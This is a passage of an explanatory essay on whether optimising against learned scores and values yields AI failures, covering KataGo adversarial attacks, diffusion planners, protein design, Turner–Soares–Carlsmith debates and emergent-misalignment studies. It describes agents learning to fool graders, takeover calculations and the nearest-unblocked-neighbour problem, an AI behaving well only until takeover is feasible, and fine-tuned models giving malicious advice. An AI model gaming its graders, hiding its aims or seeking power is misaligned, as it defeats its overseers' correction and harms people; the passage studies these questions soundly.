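In mazes, the unrealistic plans are easy to recognise because they go through walls. Lee and Choi (2025), in *Local Manifold Approximation and Projection for Manifold-Aware Diffusion Planning*, attribute much of the problem to inaccurate steering. Exact steering requires the logarithm of the average of exp(reward) over all the finished plans an unfinished plan could become. The second network learns the plain average of the reward instead, so its slope is wrong even if it learns that average perfectly. They prove that this error can grow with the square root of the number of values in the plan, which makes long plans for complicated robots the most vulnerable.

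Their remedy pulls the plan back toward the data after each steering step. The program finds a few recorded paths that resemble the current plan, adds noise to them to match the plan's, works out the main directions in which they vary, and removes any part of the plan that lies outside those directions. In the hardest mazes, with a four-legged robot, keeping plans closer to the recorded paths raised Diffuser's average score from 13.3 to 34.2, and raised the score of a version that plans through subgoals from 55.3 to 86.7.

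The generator can also make errors. Diffuser sometimes planned a route through a wall when it had only a start and a goal, with no reward to maximize. Lee, Kim and Choi (2023) point out in *Refining Diffusion Planner for Reliable Behavior Synthesis by Automatic Detection of Infeasible Plans* that diffusion models are not guaranteed to produce feasible plans. They trained another network to detect unreliable plans and used it to steer the planner away from them. The detector was also imperfect, and steering by it could produce adversarial plans, so they added a further safeguard.

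### Games, where the result corrects the score

Programs in the style of AlphaZero, DeepMind's game player, do exactly what critics warn about. They search hard for whatever a learned score rates highest, and they became far better than any person at Go. AlphaZero had no human games to imitate. KataGo, the strongest Go program that anyone can download, learns in much the same way, as Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) describe in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*. Its network has two main outputs, one that suggests promising moves and one that estimates the chance of winning from a position. Training goes like this:

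1. The program plays against itself. Before each move, it explores a tree of possible continuations, concentrating on moves that the network suggests and on positions that it rates highly.
2. It plays a move that the search favoured.
3. When the game ends, the rules of Go determine who won.
4. Training adjusts the suggested moves toward the ones the search preferred, and the estimated chances toward the actual result.

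Suppose the network gives a position a 90 percent chance of winning when the true chance is 50 percent. The search will steer toward that position, so the program will reach it repeatedly and lose half of those games. Those losses become training data, and the estimate falls. Optimising against a flawed score therefore improves the score. Christiano's proposal for handling strange inputs relies on the same kind of correction. This correction is easy in Go because games are quick to play, a lost game does no harm, and the rules are known exactly, so there is no learned world model to exploit.

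### Beating the superhuman programs

This process corrects mistakes only in the positions that self-play reaches. Wang and colleagues searched for mistakes in other positions by training a second program, the adversary, to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to the numbers inside it, and it learned only from its own moves.

Their first adversary beat KataGo in 99.9 percent of games when KataGo played without search, by getting it to pass early and end the game while behind on points. Training this adversary took only 0.13 percent of the computing power used to train KataGo. The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too soon and repeated the attack. The new adversary, trained with about 14 percent of KataGo's training computation, learned to exploit a more serious weakness. It gets KataGo to build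 a large group of stones in a ring, then surrounds and captures the ring. KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at above 99 percent for most of the game, and the estimate often falls only one move before the capture.

The adversary loses to amateur Go players, and it beats KataGo only because KataGo misjudges rings. This mistake is simple enough for people to exploit. One of the researchers, a strong player, learned how from the adversary's games and won more than 90 percent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, including one in which the bot had a nine-stone head start.

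KataGo's developer responded by starting 0.08 percent of training games from positions in which the trick was under way. This made KataGo nearly immune to the original adversary, but after further training the adversary was winning again with a slightly different ring. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) then tested three defences: more of the developer's training, nine rounds in which an adversary and a defender took turns improving, and a new Go program built on a different kind of network, the transformer, in case the weakness came from KataGo's design.

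In the table, a visit is one walk down the tree of possible continuations, so more visits mean a deeper search before each move. At 4,096 visits, KataGo is stronger than the best human players.

| Go program under attack | Visits per move | Adversary's share of wins |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest KataGo of 2022 | no search | 100% |
| Same | 4,096 | 97.3% |
| Same | 1,000,000 | 82% |
| Same | 10,000,000 | 72% |
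| May 2023, after the developer's first defence | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023, ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023, a new kind of attack | 512 | 91% |
| May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds, last adversary in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds, newly trained adversary | 512 | 81% |

The percentages at 1 million and 10 million visits come from only 50 games each. The transformer program, which played at a professional level, also lost to ring attacks. The new kind of attack got the December 2023 network to give away two stones for nothing and so lose a much larger area.

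Deeper search helped the defenders, but KataGo still lost most games at 10 million visits per move, which take over an hour on good home hardware. In each of the nine rounds, the defender learned to win more than 95 percent of games against the adversaries it had already faced, given enough search, but then lost to the next variation. People find these variations similar and about equally easy to stop. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play itself is the cause, because a program that plays only copies of itself has little incentive to explore strategies that neither copy tends to choose.

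Go offers some support to both Soares's critics and his defenders. A program that maximises its own learned score became superhuman rather than producing nonsense, because real results kept correcting the score. But the score still had large errors after millions of games, and a much weaker program trained to look for those errors found them. Correction by real results worked well against the extremal form of Goodhart's law, where a program's own search leads it to overrated positions, and badly against the adversarial form, where somebody else looks for its mistakes. Wang and colleagues saw some hope of defending against such attacks, since beating the retrained KataGo took more computation for each gain in win rate, and much more adversarial training might eventually make an attack require too much computation.

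### Proteins

Protein design is closer to the optimists' hopes for AI, because people want molecules that have never existed. A protein is a chain of amino acids, which come in 20 common kinds, and their order determines the shape the chain folds into. DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the shape from the sequence. Researchers soon ran it backward, much as Fleuret and others had done with image classifiers, by starting with a random sequence and searching for one that AlphaFold predicted with high confidence would fold neatly.

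In 2022 Justas Dauparas, David Baker and colleagues reported that Baker's laboratory had used bacteria to produce about 150 of these proteins. AlphaFold had given all of them high confidence scores, but most didn't dissolve, which usually means that a protein has folded badly or stuck to its neighbours. The typical yield was 9 milligrams of dissolved protein per litre of culture.

The laboratory then kept some of the shapes and replaced their sequences using ProteinMPNN, a generator trained on known proteins to sample sequences that fit a given shape. Of 96 redesigned proteins, 73 dissolved, and 50 also formed the intended arrangement of one or more chains. The typical yield rose to 247 milligrams. So the search had found good shapes but bad sequences for them, and nobody could have told from AlphaFold's confidence alone which part was wrong.

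RFdiffusion, which Joseph Watson, Baker and colleagues published in 2023, replaced the search for shapes as well. It generates protein shapes from noise by diffusion, much as Diffuser generates plans. In one test, the researchers designed proteins to attach to chosen targets, such as a protein on the surface of the influenza virus. RFdiffusion generated the shapes, ProteinMPNN designed the sequences, and the researchers used AlphaFold to choose which designs to make. They made 95 designs for each of five targets, and 19 percent bound. Older methods based on simulated physics had a success rate about a hundred times lower on the same targets. AlphaFold's score was still useful here because the researchers used it only to choose among proteins that a generator had already made plausible.

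BindCraft, which Martin Pacesa, Bruno Correia and colleagues published in 2025, weakens the case for generators over optimisers. It returns to optimising through AlphaFold, starting from a random sequence and following the slope of AlphaFold's score to find a protein that should attach to the target. Across 12 targets, between 10 and 100 percent of the designs for each target bound, with an average of 46.3 percent. That figure isn't directly comparable with RFdiffusion's 19 percent, because the targets and tests differed, but it is far better than the failures of 2022.

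As it searches, BindCraft switches among several separately trained versions of AlphaFold, so a sequence that exploits a quirk of one version gains little. A version of ProteinMPNN trained only on soluble proteins then rewrites the parts of the sequence that don't touch the target. Finally, a version of AlphaFold that was trained only on single proteins and not used in the search must predict the same arrangement, which must also pass physics-based checks.

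### Plausible plans and real outcomes

Searches went wrong when only a learned score limited them. Ordinary optimisers exploited world models, and the first searches through AlphaFold produced proteins that clumped. One fix is to keep outputs close to real examples, as Diffuser, ProteinMPNN and RFdiffusion do. Another is to check them against real results. KataGo doesn't have to stay close to examples, but it relies on the true results of millions of games. BindCraft combines the two, with help from a generator and laboratory tests that catch the designs that fail. The critic in the 2022 thread was therefore right that doing better than people usually takes search, but wrong to suggest that search soon produces the feared failures.

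It is harder to say whether either fix would work for an AI system that acts on learned human values. Go and protein design have clear results that don't depend on the predicted score, such as whether a stone is captured or a protein dissolves. The results of a plan to reform an economy may take decades to appear, and the people judging them may be mistaken or deceived. A failed plan on that scale might also leave nobody able to try again, whereas a failed protein costs only a little money.

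Staying close to real examples can also fail to rule out harmful plans. It worked for mazes because a path made of ordinary steps is usually possible, and the task required only a possible path. A plan to take control of a country can also consist of ordinary steps, such as buying companies, hiring people and persuading voters, and a generator trained on human history would assign each of them a reasonable probability.

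## Arguments about whether an agent would search for what its own values rate highest

Diffuser and KataGo search for high scores because their programmers wrote a search and gave it a score. An AI system that learns values in training might not search for what those values rate highest, and Soares's remark about the most face-like image matters only if it does.

Turner thinks agents don't search for what their own values rate highest. In the 2022 thread about Soares's tweet, he used himself as an example. He may have a concept of an awesome relationship, but he isn't looking for the relationship that would activate this concept as strongly as possible, though he would be strongly inclined to pursue it if he ever found himself considering it. He expected the same of AI agents.

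### Values as habits of choice

Turner (2022) gave the reasoning behind this in *Alignment allows "nonrobust" decision-influences and doesn't require robust grading*. He defines a value as a set of influences on decisions that past rewards built up, each active only in certain situations. Someone who values candy might have a few thousand such influences. One makes the person reach for candy that comes into view. Another makes the person plan to get some when hungry, low on sugar and near a supply. A third makes the person salivate on hearing the word. Without the third, the person would still value candy in the normal way. But if the idea of a flower replaced the idea of candy in all of them, the person would eat flowers when hungry. Some errors in a value therefore do much more damage than others.

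On this account, a value is a bundle of habits, which doesn't assign a number to every possible future, so nobody can literally maximise it. Someone could still search for the input that activates the candy habits most strongly, but Turner expects this search would probably find an adversarial example, even in a person who truly likes candy.

Turner compares two children whose mother wants them to work hard at school. One cares about whether his mother would judge him to be working hard, and the other cares about working hard. As the first child gets cleverer, he looks for anything that will win a good judgement, so his mother has to correctly judge every plan he could think of. The second child has no reason to fool anybody, including himself. Turner applies the same reasoning to an AI that values diamonds. It could think through a plan in which it simulates a hostile superintelligence that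 persuades it the plan will make many diamonds. But it can predict that this line of thought won't lead to diamonds, so it works on its methods for making them instead.

Turner claimed that an agent won't search for adversarial inputs itself, though he granted that it can receive one, as KataGo did from the program trained to beat it. He still thought that values matter, and that a superintelligent agent that cared mainly about paperclips and optimised the whole future would kill everyone.

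### Considering many plans

The obvious reply is that a strong planner considers many plans and picks the one it rates highest, so it tends to pick one it has overrated. This effect is called the optimiser's curse. Turner accepts that it occurs but thinks its severity varies. If he is grumpy while considering one of three research projects, he may pass over the best one, but he doesn't expect the mistake to be fatal.

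Some arithmetic supports him. In the earlier example of a planner whose errors follow a bell curve, the planner overrated its choice among a thousand equally good plans by about 3.2 units. With three plans the figure is about 0.85, and with a billion it is about 6, only seven times as large. But this depends on the bell curve. If errors have the heavy tail described earlier, with a 1/t³ chance of exceeding t, the planner overrates its choice among a billion plans by more than a thousand units.

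Turner also sketched a planner in code, which he called preliminary. It starts with the plan of doing nothing, asks a generator for five possible changes, and accepts the first that raises the predicted number of diamonds. It repeats this until the generator can't find an improvement. Each round applies only mild optimisation pressure, making a particular change at most five times as probable as it was under the generator alone, but the effect multiplies. Thirty rounds can make a particular plan up to 5³⁰ times as probable, which is nearly 10²¹. That is a divergence of up to 48 nats, about as much as it took to push the one-number example to −10. Shah made the same objection without the numbers. He wrote that a planner that compares only two or three plans isn't safer for that reason, because something had to produce those plans.

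Turner's case therefore rests mainly on the agent's foresight about its own mistakes. In an imagined exchange, Turner has Soares object that getting smarter looks a lot like considering more options, which would bring the curse back. Turner answers that an agent that cares about diamonds doesn't want to become smart in a way that deludes it, because it would then make fewer diamonds. The agent has to solve a kind of alignment problem for its own improved successors, but Turner thinks it would have advantages that human developers lack.

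People have some of this foresight, as when someone avoids shopping while hungry. But it works only for errors the agent can anticipate, and KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 99 percent until just before it lost its ring of stones. KataGo can't reason about its own reasoning, so it is a poor model of the agents Turner has in mind. Nobody knows how much better a reflective agent would be at finding its own blind spots.

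The closest experiment so far fits both views. Language models kept choosing images that researchers had optimised for them, but the researchers ran the search, and Turner expects an agent to favour such images once it encounters them. Giving agents the search program would be more informative. If capable agents that understood the program used it to make images for themselves, that would seriously weaken Turner's claim. If many kinds of agents didn't use it, and nothing in their training had discouraged them from doing so, his critics would have to explain why.

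### Agents that work out their own goals

A commenter under the essay thought Turner had described most people most of the time, but not people at their most effective. Suppose the child who cares about working hard has to leave school in a pandemic. He moves to a tropical island with a grandmother who never disciplines him, and his lessons are recordings he can put off forever. The habits he formed at school no longer apply, but he can still decide that hard work is his goal, predict what will distract him, and plan around it. The commenter argued that a clever enough agent will study its own habits, work out what they are for, and pursue that directly in any situation.

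An agent that replaces its habits with a more abstract aim could end up doing harm. A kind person might start with habits such as not killing, cheering people up and being a good friend, combine them into the single aim of maximising welfare, and then do terrible things in pursuit of it. An AI with a habit of keeping humans around might conclude that the habit served some more abstract purpose that doesn't require humans.

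Another commenter answered that the decision to adopt a goal also comes from existing habits, and asked what it could mean to maximise a summary of a habit when the habit itself has no scale. That is a fair question about how such a mind would work, but it doesn't remove the danger. An agent that sums up its own values in a short statement is describing them by introspection, which Grace thought machine learning had made unnecessary. Like Yudkowsky's forgetful designer, it can leave out a value such as the dislike of boredom.

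If the commenter is right about this change, more capable systems should increasingly act as if they had one goal across very different situations, even where their trained habits would have led them to act differently. The study of language models' preferences found that larger models chose between experiences more consistently. This is slight evidence for the commenter's view, because a consistent ranking falls far short of a single goal that governs behaviour.

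### Mistaken by whose standard

Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, thought that Turner had hidden the conflict. Suppose a programmer wants diamonds, and the AI learns a slightly different idea of what a diamond is. If the AI finds an easy way to make things that fit its own idea, the programmer will think it is exploiting a loophole, while the AI will think it has found an excellent way to make diamonds. Foreseeing its own errors doesn't help the AI, because by its own standard this isn't an error.

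Shah made a similar point with a third child, who values challenging things that require hard work. This child enrols in harder and harder courses and gets worse and worse grades. Shah agreed with Turner that deleting one habit wouldn't destroy a value, but he worried about an AI acquiring the wrong habits. A trainer might reward an AI for a plan that produced pictures of diamonds, having mistaken them for real ones. Or the trainer might reward it for thinking of diamonds as pretty, transparent rocks, and it might later fill the universe with clear quartz.

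Turner replied that having different values from someone is not the same as searching for ways to exploit the difference. If he likes lattes and his child likes mochas, the child isn't looking for drinks that he will hate. If an AI wanted paperclips and people wanted love, he wrote, its plans would be bad for people because it would take the resources they need. This answers the idea that an agent would hunt for flaws in human values, but the AI would still harm people.

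Turner and Shah agreed more than their exchange suggests. Shah didn't think an agent needs perfect values, and he would have been happy with an AI that had his own current ones. They disagreed about how likely training is to produce values that close to a human's. Researchers could study this directly by training agents that are sometimes mistakenly rewarded for pictures of diamonds, then putting them in situations where real diamonds and pictures call for different actions. If the agents consistently chose real diamonds, that would support Turner, particularly if more capable agents did the same.

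### Having a concept and being driven by it

Everyone in this dispute expects capable systems to know what people mean by a diamond, a face or kindness. Turner's second child also cares about the thing itself, and Yudkowsky and Soares argue in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that training won't reliably produce that. Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), a critique of the book, summarises their argument in these steps:

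1. Current methods will give AI systems a tangle of strange drives that happened to earn high reward in training.
2. The world that would best satisfy those drives is one that people would find basically worthless.
3. A superintelligent system would be able to take over the world and build it.

On this view, generated faces provide no reassurance, because they show that a model has a concept, while the first step concerns what moves the model to act. An old phrase for this distinction is "the genie knows but doesn't care," and the forum discussion of language models had raised the same point with its paperclip machine.

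The book also gives a reason to expect trouble even if no agent searches for a strange maximum. In a passage that Carlsmith quotes, Yudkowsky and Soares reason that an AI with many complicated preferences will probably have at least one that it can never fully satisfy, because it can always do a little better by using a little more matter and energy. Such an agent might fit Turner's description in every detail and never try to excite its own concepts, yet it would still keep expanding. If it made ordinary diamonds without end, it would leave no room for people.

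Carlsmith has two objections to this step. The AI could end up fixated on one thing, such as reward, rather than having many drives, though he doesn't present this as reassuring. More importantly, one insatiable preference doesn't determine what the whole agent does. The same AI might be averse to lying or killing people, or fear the consequences of a failed attempt at power, and these motives together could outweigh its wish for more. He thinks Yudkowsky and Soares assume, in effect, that taking over the world would have no downside for the AI.

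He also doubts their first step, though he doesn't reject it. Yudkowsky and Soares often compare AI training with evolution, which selected people for passing on their genes and produced creatures who care about many other things. Evolution couldn't have made people care about genetic fitness directly, because nobody had that concept until recently. But language models learn what honesty and helpfulness mean from human text before developers train them to behave well, which makes it more likely, though not certain, that training will build their motives out of those concepts. He was also struck by how easily fairly basic training had produced decent behaviour, including in situations somewhat unlike the training ones. He argued that people who treat each bizarre incident as evidence that alignment is hard should also count the many occasions when nothing bizarre happened.

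Learning a concept early helps only if the training signal favours it over its neighbours. Carlsmith imagines an AI motivated by "schmonesty", a concept that leads to honest behaviour throughout training but differs from honesty in certain other cases. Training alone can't separate the two, because they earn the same reward. Observing an AI in cases where they differ could separate them, and this evidence is also the most likely to change minds about the first step of the book's argument. If agents repeatedly stayed honest even though a simpler imitation of honesty had earned just as much reward, Yudkowsky and Soares would have to explain why. Agents with drives that people couldn't recognise would be evidence against Carlsmith's view. He wrote in 2025 that the misbehaviour seen until then had mostly served recognisable goals, such as finishing a task.

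### Judging faces and judging worlds

Fernandez had objected that people are much better at judging faces than worlds, which matters because a training signal is only as good as the people who provide it. In a recorded conversation later in 2022, he and Ege Erdil, who works on forecasting AI progress, discussed how much this weakens the analogy.

Fernandez's example was an AI that guards a diamond in a room. In many situations the diamond would look to a person as if it were still there when it wasn't, for instance if somebody had tampered with the camera. This can't happen with a portrait, because a picture that looks like a face to everyone is a picture of a face. Erdil added that an AI trained on human approval might learn to predict what people will believe instead of what is true, which could be easier to learn because simulating a person may take less work than simulating the world.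 Alignment researchers call the task of getting a model to report what it knows "eliciting latent knowledge".

Fernandez suggested training a model to score possible worlds cautiously, giving high scores only to worlds that people were confident were good and low scores whenever people were unsure or disagreed. This would filter out plans that merely confuse the judges, but Erdil pointed out that an AI could propose worlds that people would confidently misjudge. Fernandez still concluded that Grace had accomplished something by moving the problem from the complexity of human values, which machine learning seems able to handle, to the reliability of human judgement.

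Erdil's other objection was about stakes. He thought that a face generator would make one or two very unrealistic pictures in a million. This hardly matters, because a bad picture does no harm and developers can correct the model afterward. But a low average error rate doesn't limit the damage from a single mistake. If a million copies of an AI each made a thousand decisions a day, an error rate of one in a million would produce a thousand errors daily. Erdil thought that clearly no one would connect the face model's learned concept of a face to an arbitrarily powerful optimiser.

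Fernandez said that he would trust the generator even if the fate of the world depended on one drawing of a face. He thought an AI that takes a harmful action once in a million times was very different from one whose every action serves a worthless goal. He put the chance of catastrophe from general AI at 60 or 70 percent, perhaps higher, mostly because he expected AI to pursue a worthless goal, and he would have considered a world of rare mistakes good news. Erdil was less worried overall, but for his own reasons, and he thought Grace's arguments alone would have left him quite worried.

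Here too, evidence could come from questions that seem hard to judge at first but whose answers become known later, such as whether a complicated program contains a hidden flaw. Fernandez's comparison would be much weaker if training on human approval made models better at such questions and no better at hiding flaws. It would be stronger if approval kept rising while correctness stalled. Neither result would settle the matter for whole worlds, where the answer may never be known.

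### Learned similarity and the path to the outcome

Wentworth and Shah had discussed a related problem in 2019, in the exchange that began with Wentworth's objection to the word "close". Shah predicted that a vision model would form roughly the human concept of a tree, though it might lack the notion of a Christmas tree, if its training included touch and perhaps sound as well as photographs, and it could act and see the results. Wentworth agreed about trees but didn't expect this success to extend to values, because nobody knows what sort of thing values are or how to write them down. He thought that a reliable method of checking whether a model's concept matches the human one would extend from trees to values, if anybody found one.

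Wentworth compared the problem to building the world's largest bridge. Even if the record of millions of earlier bridges suggests that a bigger version of the usual design would probably stand, he argued, the engineer should refuse to build it until simulations confirm this. Shah was trying to predict whether the bridge would stand, which he thought would help people decide what to work on. He conceded that things were reasonably likely to go badly if developers froze a model's learned sense of similarity and then greatly increased its abilities, but he expected the model to keep learning. He also wanted an AI that tries to help, as a personal assistant can without a complete account of an employer's values, rather than one that guesses people's values and maximises the guess. Wentworth answered that nobody can yet define wanting or helping in the way one can point to a tree.

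A good way to test Shah's prediction would be to ask people and models which of two unfamiliar situations is more like a third, and see whether the models' answers match people's more often as models improve. But even perfect agreement might not satisfy Wentworth, because he wanted a reason to trust the model in cases that nobody had tested. To that extent, they disagreed about how much proof safety requires, which no experiment will resolve.

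A year later, Turner reviewed Grace's post and argued that nearly everybody in the discussion had left out a variable, the dynamics, meaning the process that leads from a starting point to an outcome. He defined fragility as a measure of sensitivity that depends on the starting point, the changes someone might make to it, and the dynamics. Suppose developers give the same flawed description of human values to a strict maximiser and to a milder optimiser such as a quantilizer. The flaw may ruin the first outcome and hardly affect the second. So two people who agree completely about how flawed the description is can still disagree about whether value is fragile, if one imagines a sudden takeover by a maximiser and the other imagines many weaker systems that people keep correcting.

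Wentworth preferred to keep the dynamics out of the definition, so that people could use one result about values in many scenarios. Each scenario would then enter only as a limit on which worlds an optimiser can reach. He offered a toy model, with the warning that it had a long list of problems. Start from a world that is the best possible by human values. If an optimiser with slightly different values moves the world a distance d₁ in one direction, d₂ in another and so on, the human value lost is approximately

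loss ≈ ½ (λ₁d₁² + λ₂d₂² + …)

Each λ measures how much people care about change in that direction. A move of one unit causes a loss of 0.005 when λ = 0.01 and a loss of 50 when λ = 100. If the scenario allows movement only in directions that people care little about, even a badly mistaken optimiser does little harm. The maze planners in the earlier experiments improved for a similar reason when their designers removed movement in directions that the recorded paths never took. But it is hard to know which directions have a large λ before an optimiser moves along them.

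### Doing without values fit for unlimited optimisation

In 2024 Carlsmith examined when small differences in values matter. Some values don't conflict. An agent that wants at least one paperclip, for example, would be content in a world run by one that wants as many as possible. An agent that gives some weight to what others want will partly satisfy them even when it optimises hard. He also thought that illustrating the problem with paperclips exaggerates it. An AI with a slightly wrong idea of honesty and helpfulness would probably act much like one with the right idea, unless very strong optimisation made the two diverge.

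Carlsmith also noticed that fragility affects whether an AI would try to seize power, and not only what it would do afterward. In a simplified calculation, a successful takeover is worth 1 to the AI, a failed attempt is worth 0, and a world that people continue to run is worth v. An AI with no scruples gains by trying whenever its chance of success is greater than v. If human and AI values are so far apart that v is 0.01, a 2 percent chance is enough. If v is 0.99, it needs a chance above 99 percent. Fragility therefore matters a great deal while takeover is difficult. When takeover is nearly certain to succeed, even an AI that greatly likes the human-run world has a reason to try, and Carlsmith suspected that the usual arguments apply even to an AI with perfect values.

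In his 2025 essay, he agrees with the pessimists that an AI pursuing its own long-term goals without limit would need exactly the right values, and that current methods won't provide them. But he thinks nobody needs to build such an AI, since developers can instead aim for systems that follow instructions and refuse opportunities to take power. Their motives for refusing would concern the action itself, not the state of the world that results. For example, an agent with a rule against lying won't tell a lie even if it predicts that refraining will lead it to tell five lies later. It isn't searching for the world with the fewest lies, so it doesn't matter how strange that world would be.

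Carlsmith compares choosing an action to choosing a picture of a cat. A system can look through a set of pictures, identify those that contain cats, and choose one. It can likewise look through a set of possible actions, identify those that fit a sensible reading of its instructions, and choose one. Image classifiers identify cats well enough for practical use, even in new kinds of pictures, although adversarial examples still fool them. An AI with partly alien motives might identify suitable actions equally well. It would behave strangely on some inputs, but what matters is whether it seeks power on the inputs it will actually receive.

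The comparison works best if the system chooses at random among the permitted options. Suppose an AI has a million possible actions, 1,000 of them harmful, and its sense of what its instructions permit rules out 99.9 percent of the harmful ones. One harmful action then remains among about 999,000 harmless ones, so an AI that picks at random will choose it about once in a million times. But people will also want AI systems that pursue results, such as profit over ten years. If the remaining harmful action is the most profitable, an AI that picks the most profitable permitted action will choose it every time.

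Carlsmith discusses this problem, usually called the nearest unblocked neighbour. For example, an AI that won't lie finds a way to take over without quite lying. He thinks developers can reduce the danger by limiting what the AI can do, so that its motives have fewer routes to power to block. They also have to give the rule a suitable weight, because an AI that gives it too little will break it when the stakes are high, while one that treats it as absolute may become obsessed with the smallest risk of a violation and stop being useful. He thinks it is extremely dangerous to rely on strange motives to restrain AI systems that are smarter than people, and he hopes to need this approach only briefly, while weaker systems help researchers find something better. He was about to join Anthropic when he published the essay, and said he was speaking only for himself.

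Carlsmith proposes to settle as much as possible by experiment, for example by training an AI on one range of choices and checking how it behaves on others. If agents kept to the spirit of their instructions in situations very unlike their training, even when breaking them brought large rewards, this would support him. If they obeyed the wording but worked around the purpose, it would support Yudkowsky and Soares. But researchers can't safely test the situation that matters most, in which an AI could really take over. An AI that behaves well only because it has noticed that it can't yet take over would pass every test, and Carlsmith says his argument gives no extra reassurance about this case.

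## Observations: how language-model agents trained by reinforcement learning behave

Developers already train language models as agents that write software, run experiments and search the internet. None of these agents could take over the world, so their behavior can't settle Carlsmith's main question. But they have gone through real training on imperfect scores, and researchers have examined how thousands of them behaved.

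### Generators that train on graded tasks

A language-model agent begins as an ordinary text generator, trained to predict an enormous collection of text in a stage called pretraining. A second stage, post-training, turns it into an assistant. Developers train it on example conversations, against reward models, and by reinforcement learning on tasks, where a grader scores each attempt. For a programming task, the grader is often a set of tests that the program has to pass.

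Such an agent falls between the two sides of the face analogy. Reinforcement learning favours high scores, as Soares's maximiser does, but it starts from what the generator already tends to produce. The earlier β formula gives an idealised picture of this mixture. Suppose a grader gives 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. As β grows, the failing attempts disappear, while the passing ones keep their original proportions relative to one another. If the starting model solves a task honestly in 10 percent of its attempts and fools the grader in 0.1 percent, about 1 percent of its attempts will be cheating after training. If it solves the task honestly in only 0.1 percent and fools the grader as often as before, half will be. If the task is impossible, all of them will be, because cheating is the only way to pass.

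Real training doesn't follow the formula exactly, and a trick that works on one task can spread to others. Still, the arithmetic gives one reason why hard goals could push a system toward strange solutions, as the critics expected. Even a model with no preference for cheating can learn to cheat if it finds a way to cheat more often than it finds an answer.

### The assistant as a learned character

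Anthropic researchers Marks, Lindsey and Olah argue in *The Persona Selection Model* (2026) that these agents still behave much like what they learned to generate. To predict a story or a forum thread well, a model has to represent the people in it, including their beliefs, goals and moods. The researchers call these characters personas. In their account, post-training selects and refines one persona, the assistant, whose traits explain most of the behavior users see. They credit the idea to several earlier writers.

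Some of the evidence is behaviour that post-training is unlikely to have rewarded. Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a short public version, reports that Claude once told employees it would deliver snacks in person, wearing a navy blazer and a red tie. In another case, researchers wrote the beginning of Claude Opus 4's private reasoning, stopping partway through a sentence about its secret goal. The model completed the sentence by giving the goal as making paperclips. Stories about dangerous AI often feature this goal, and a model asked to play an AI with a secret would take it from them.

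Lu and colleagues (2025), whose work Marks and colleagues describe, found a direction in models' internal activity that separates the assistant from other characters. This direction already exists before post-training, when it appears to represent helpful, professional people.

Post-training selects the assistant character, whose preferences can also affect text the assistant isn't supposed to be writing. In one test, researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a passage in which a user proposes two tasks and flips a coin to choose between them. The model had to continue the user's text by reporting how the coin landed. Heads meant a harmless probability question, and tails meant a request for help poisoning a city's water. The model gave heads a probability of 88 percent and tails 1 percent. Across 50 versions of the test, the pretrained model typically stayed near 50 percent. Marks and colleagues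 offer several explanations, including that the assistant's traits leak into everything the model generates.

They also describe how an optimiser could go unnoticed behind ordinary characters. A model trained to keep users engaged might learn to choose whichever character each user finds most engaging. Every reply would sound like a normal person, and no character would have the goal of holding the user's attention, but the choice among them would serve that goal. This resembles best-of-n sampling, with characters in place of single answers. Inspecting typical outputs one at a time wouldn't reveal this selection.

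Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of an agent's behaviour their theory covers. AlphaZero's self-play showed that goal-directed behaviour can develop without any characters to draw on, and much heavier post-training might produce more such behaviour in language models. Post-training grew substantially during 2025, and their impression, which they did not test by measurement, was that the theory had not become less useful.

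### A narrow lesson and a general villain

The strongest evidence that models reuse characters comes from experiments in which training had unintended effects. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on about 6,000 programming requests, each answered with insecure code and no warning. The model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations that had nothing to do with programming. The researchers called this effect emergent misalignment.

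*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that training on secure code did not have this effect, nor did training on insecure code that the user had requested for educational purposes. The effect seems to have come from what the code implied about its writer. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) repeated the insecure-code training on two GPT models and two of Alibaba's Qwen models. Alignment scores fell in all four, measured on eight open-ended questions asked 30 times each.

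Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found that training a model on bad advice can make it misaligned well beyond the subject of that advice, just as training on bad code can. They trained copies of GPT-4o on incorrect answers in eight subjects, such as health, law and car repair. When asked for quick ways to make money, a copy trained on wrong car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Copies trained on correct advice in the same subjects did not become misaligned.

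The OpenAI team got a similar result by rewarding o3-mini, a model that reasons in writing before it answers, for giving incorrect answers. A reward is a single number, which carries far less information than thousands of written examples, so they suspected that training was bringing out something the model already had. In some of its written reasoning, o3-mini referred to a "bad boy persona". In GPT-4o, they compared 2.1 million internal features before and after the harmful training and narrowed them to ten that strongly controlled the bad behaviour. Amplifying the most powerful one made an ordinary GPT-4o misaligned, and suppressing it made the misaligned models behave better. In pretraining text, this feature responds to quotations from morally questionable characters.

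Marks and colleagues discuss the view that each training example works as evidence about who is speaking. Such evidence could build up fast. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one in a thousand possible speakers is malicious, that a malicious speaker puts insecure code into 90 percent of answers, and that everyone else does so by mistake in 1 percent. One insecure answer raises the probability of malice from 0.1 percent to about 8 percent, and a second raises it to 89 percent. If the user had asked for insecure code, both kinds of speaker would have supplied it, and the probability would hardly change. The effect is less regular in real models. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, describe it as broad but uneven across questions. They could partly predict which answers would go bad from the model's internal activity before the narrow training,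 which again suggests that the training draws on something already in the model.

Both sides of the dispute can cite these results. The model came to behave like a recognisable villain, as we would expect if it learned its values from the people and characters in its training text. But Grace's argument also relied on learning errors being small, and here a narrow fault in the training data changed the model's behaviour on subjects the data didn't cover. It is as if a portrait generator trained on slightly wrong ears produced a good portrait of a different person.

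The tests were also better at detecting malice than at detecting stranger behaviour. Wang and colleagues defined misalignment as malicious intent, or the promotion of illegal or unethical acts. When a model gave an incoherent answer, they sampled another. The models became both more misaligned and more incoherent as reinforcement learning continued, so the researchers used the latest version that was still incoherent less than 5 percent of the time. This is a sensible way to study malice, but it doesn't show what much stronger optimisation pressure would have produced.

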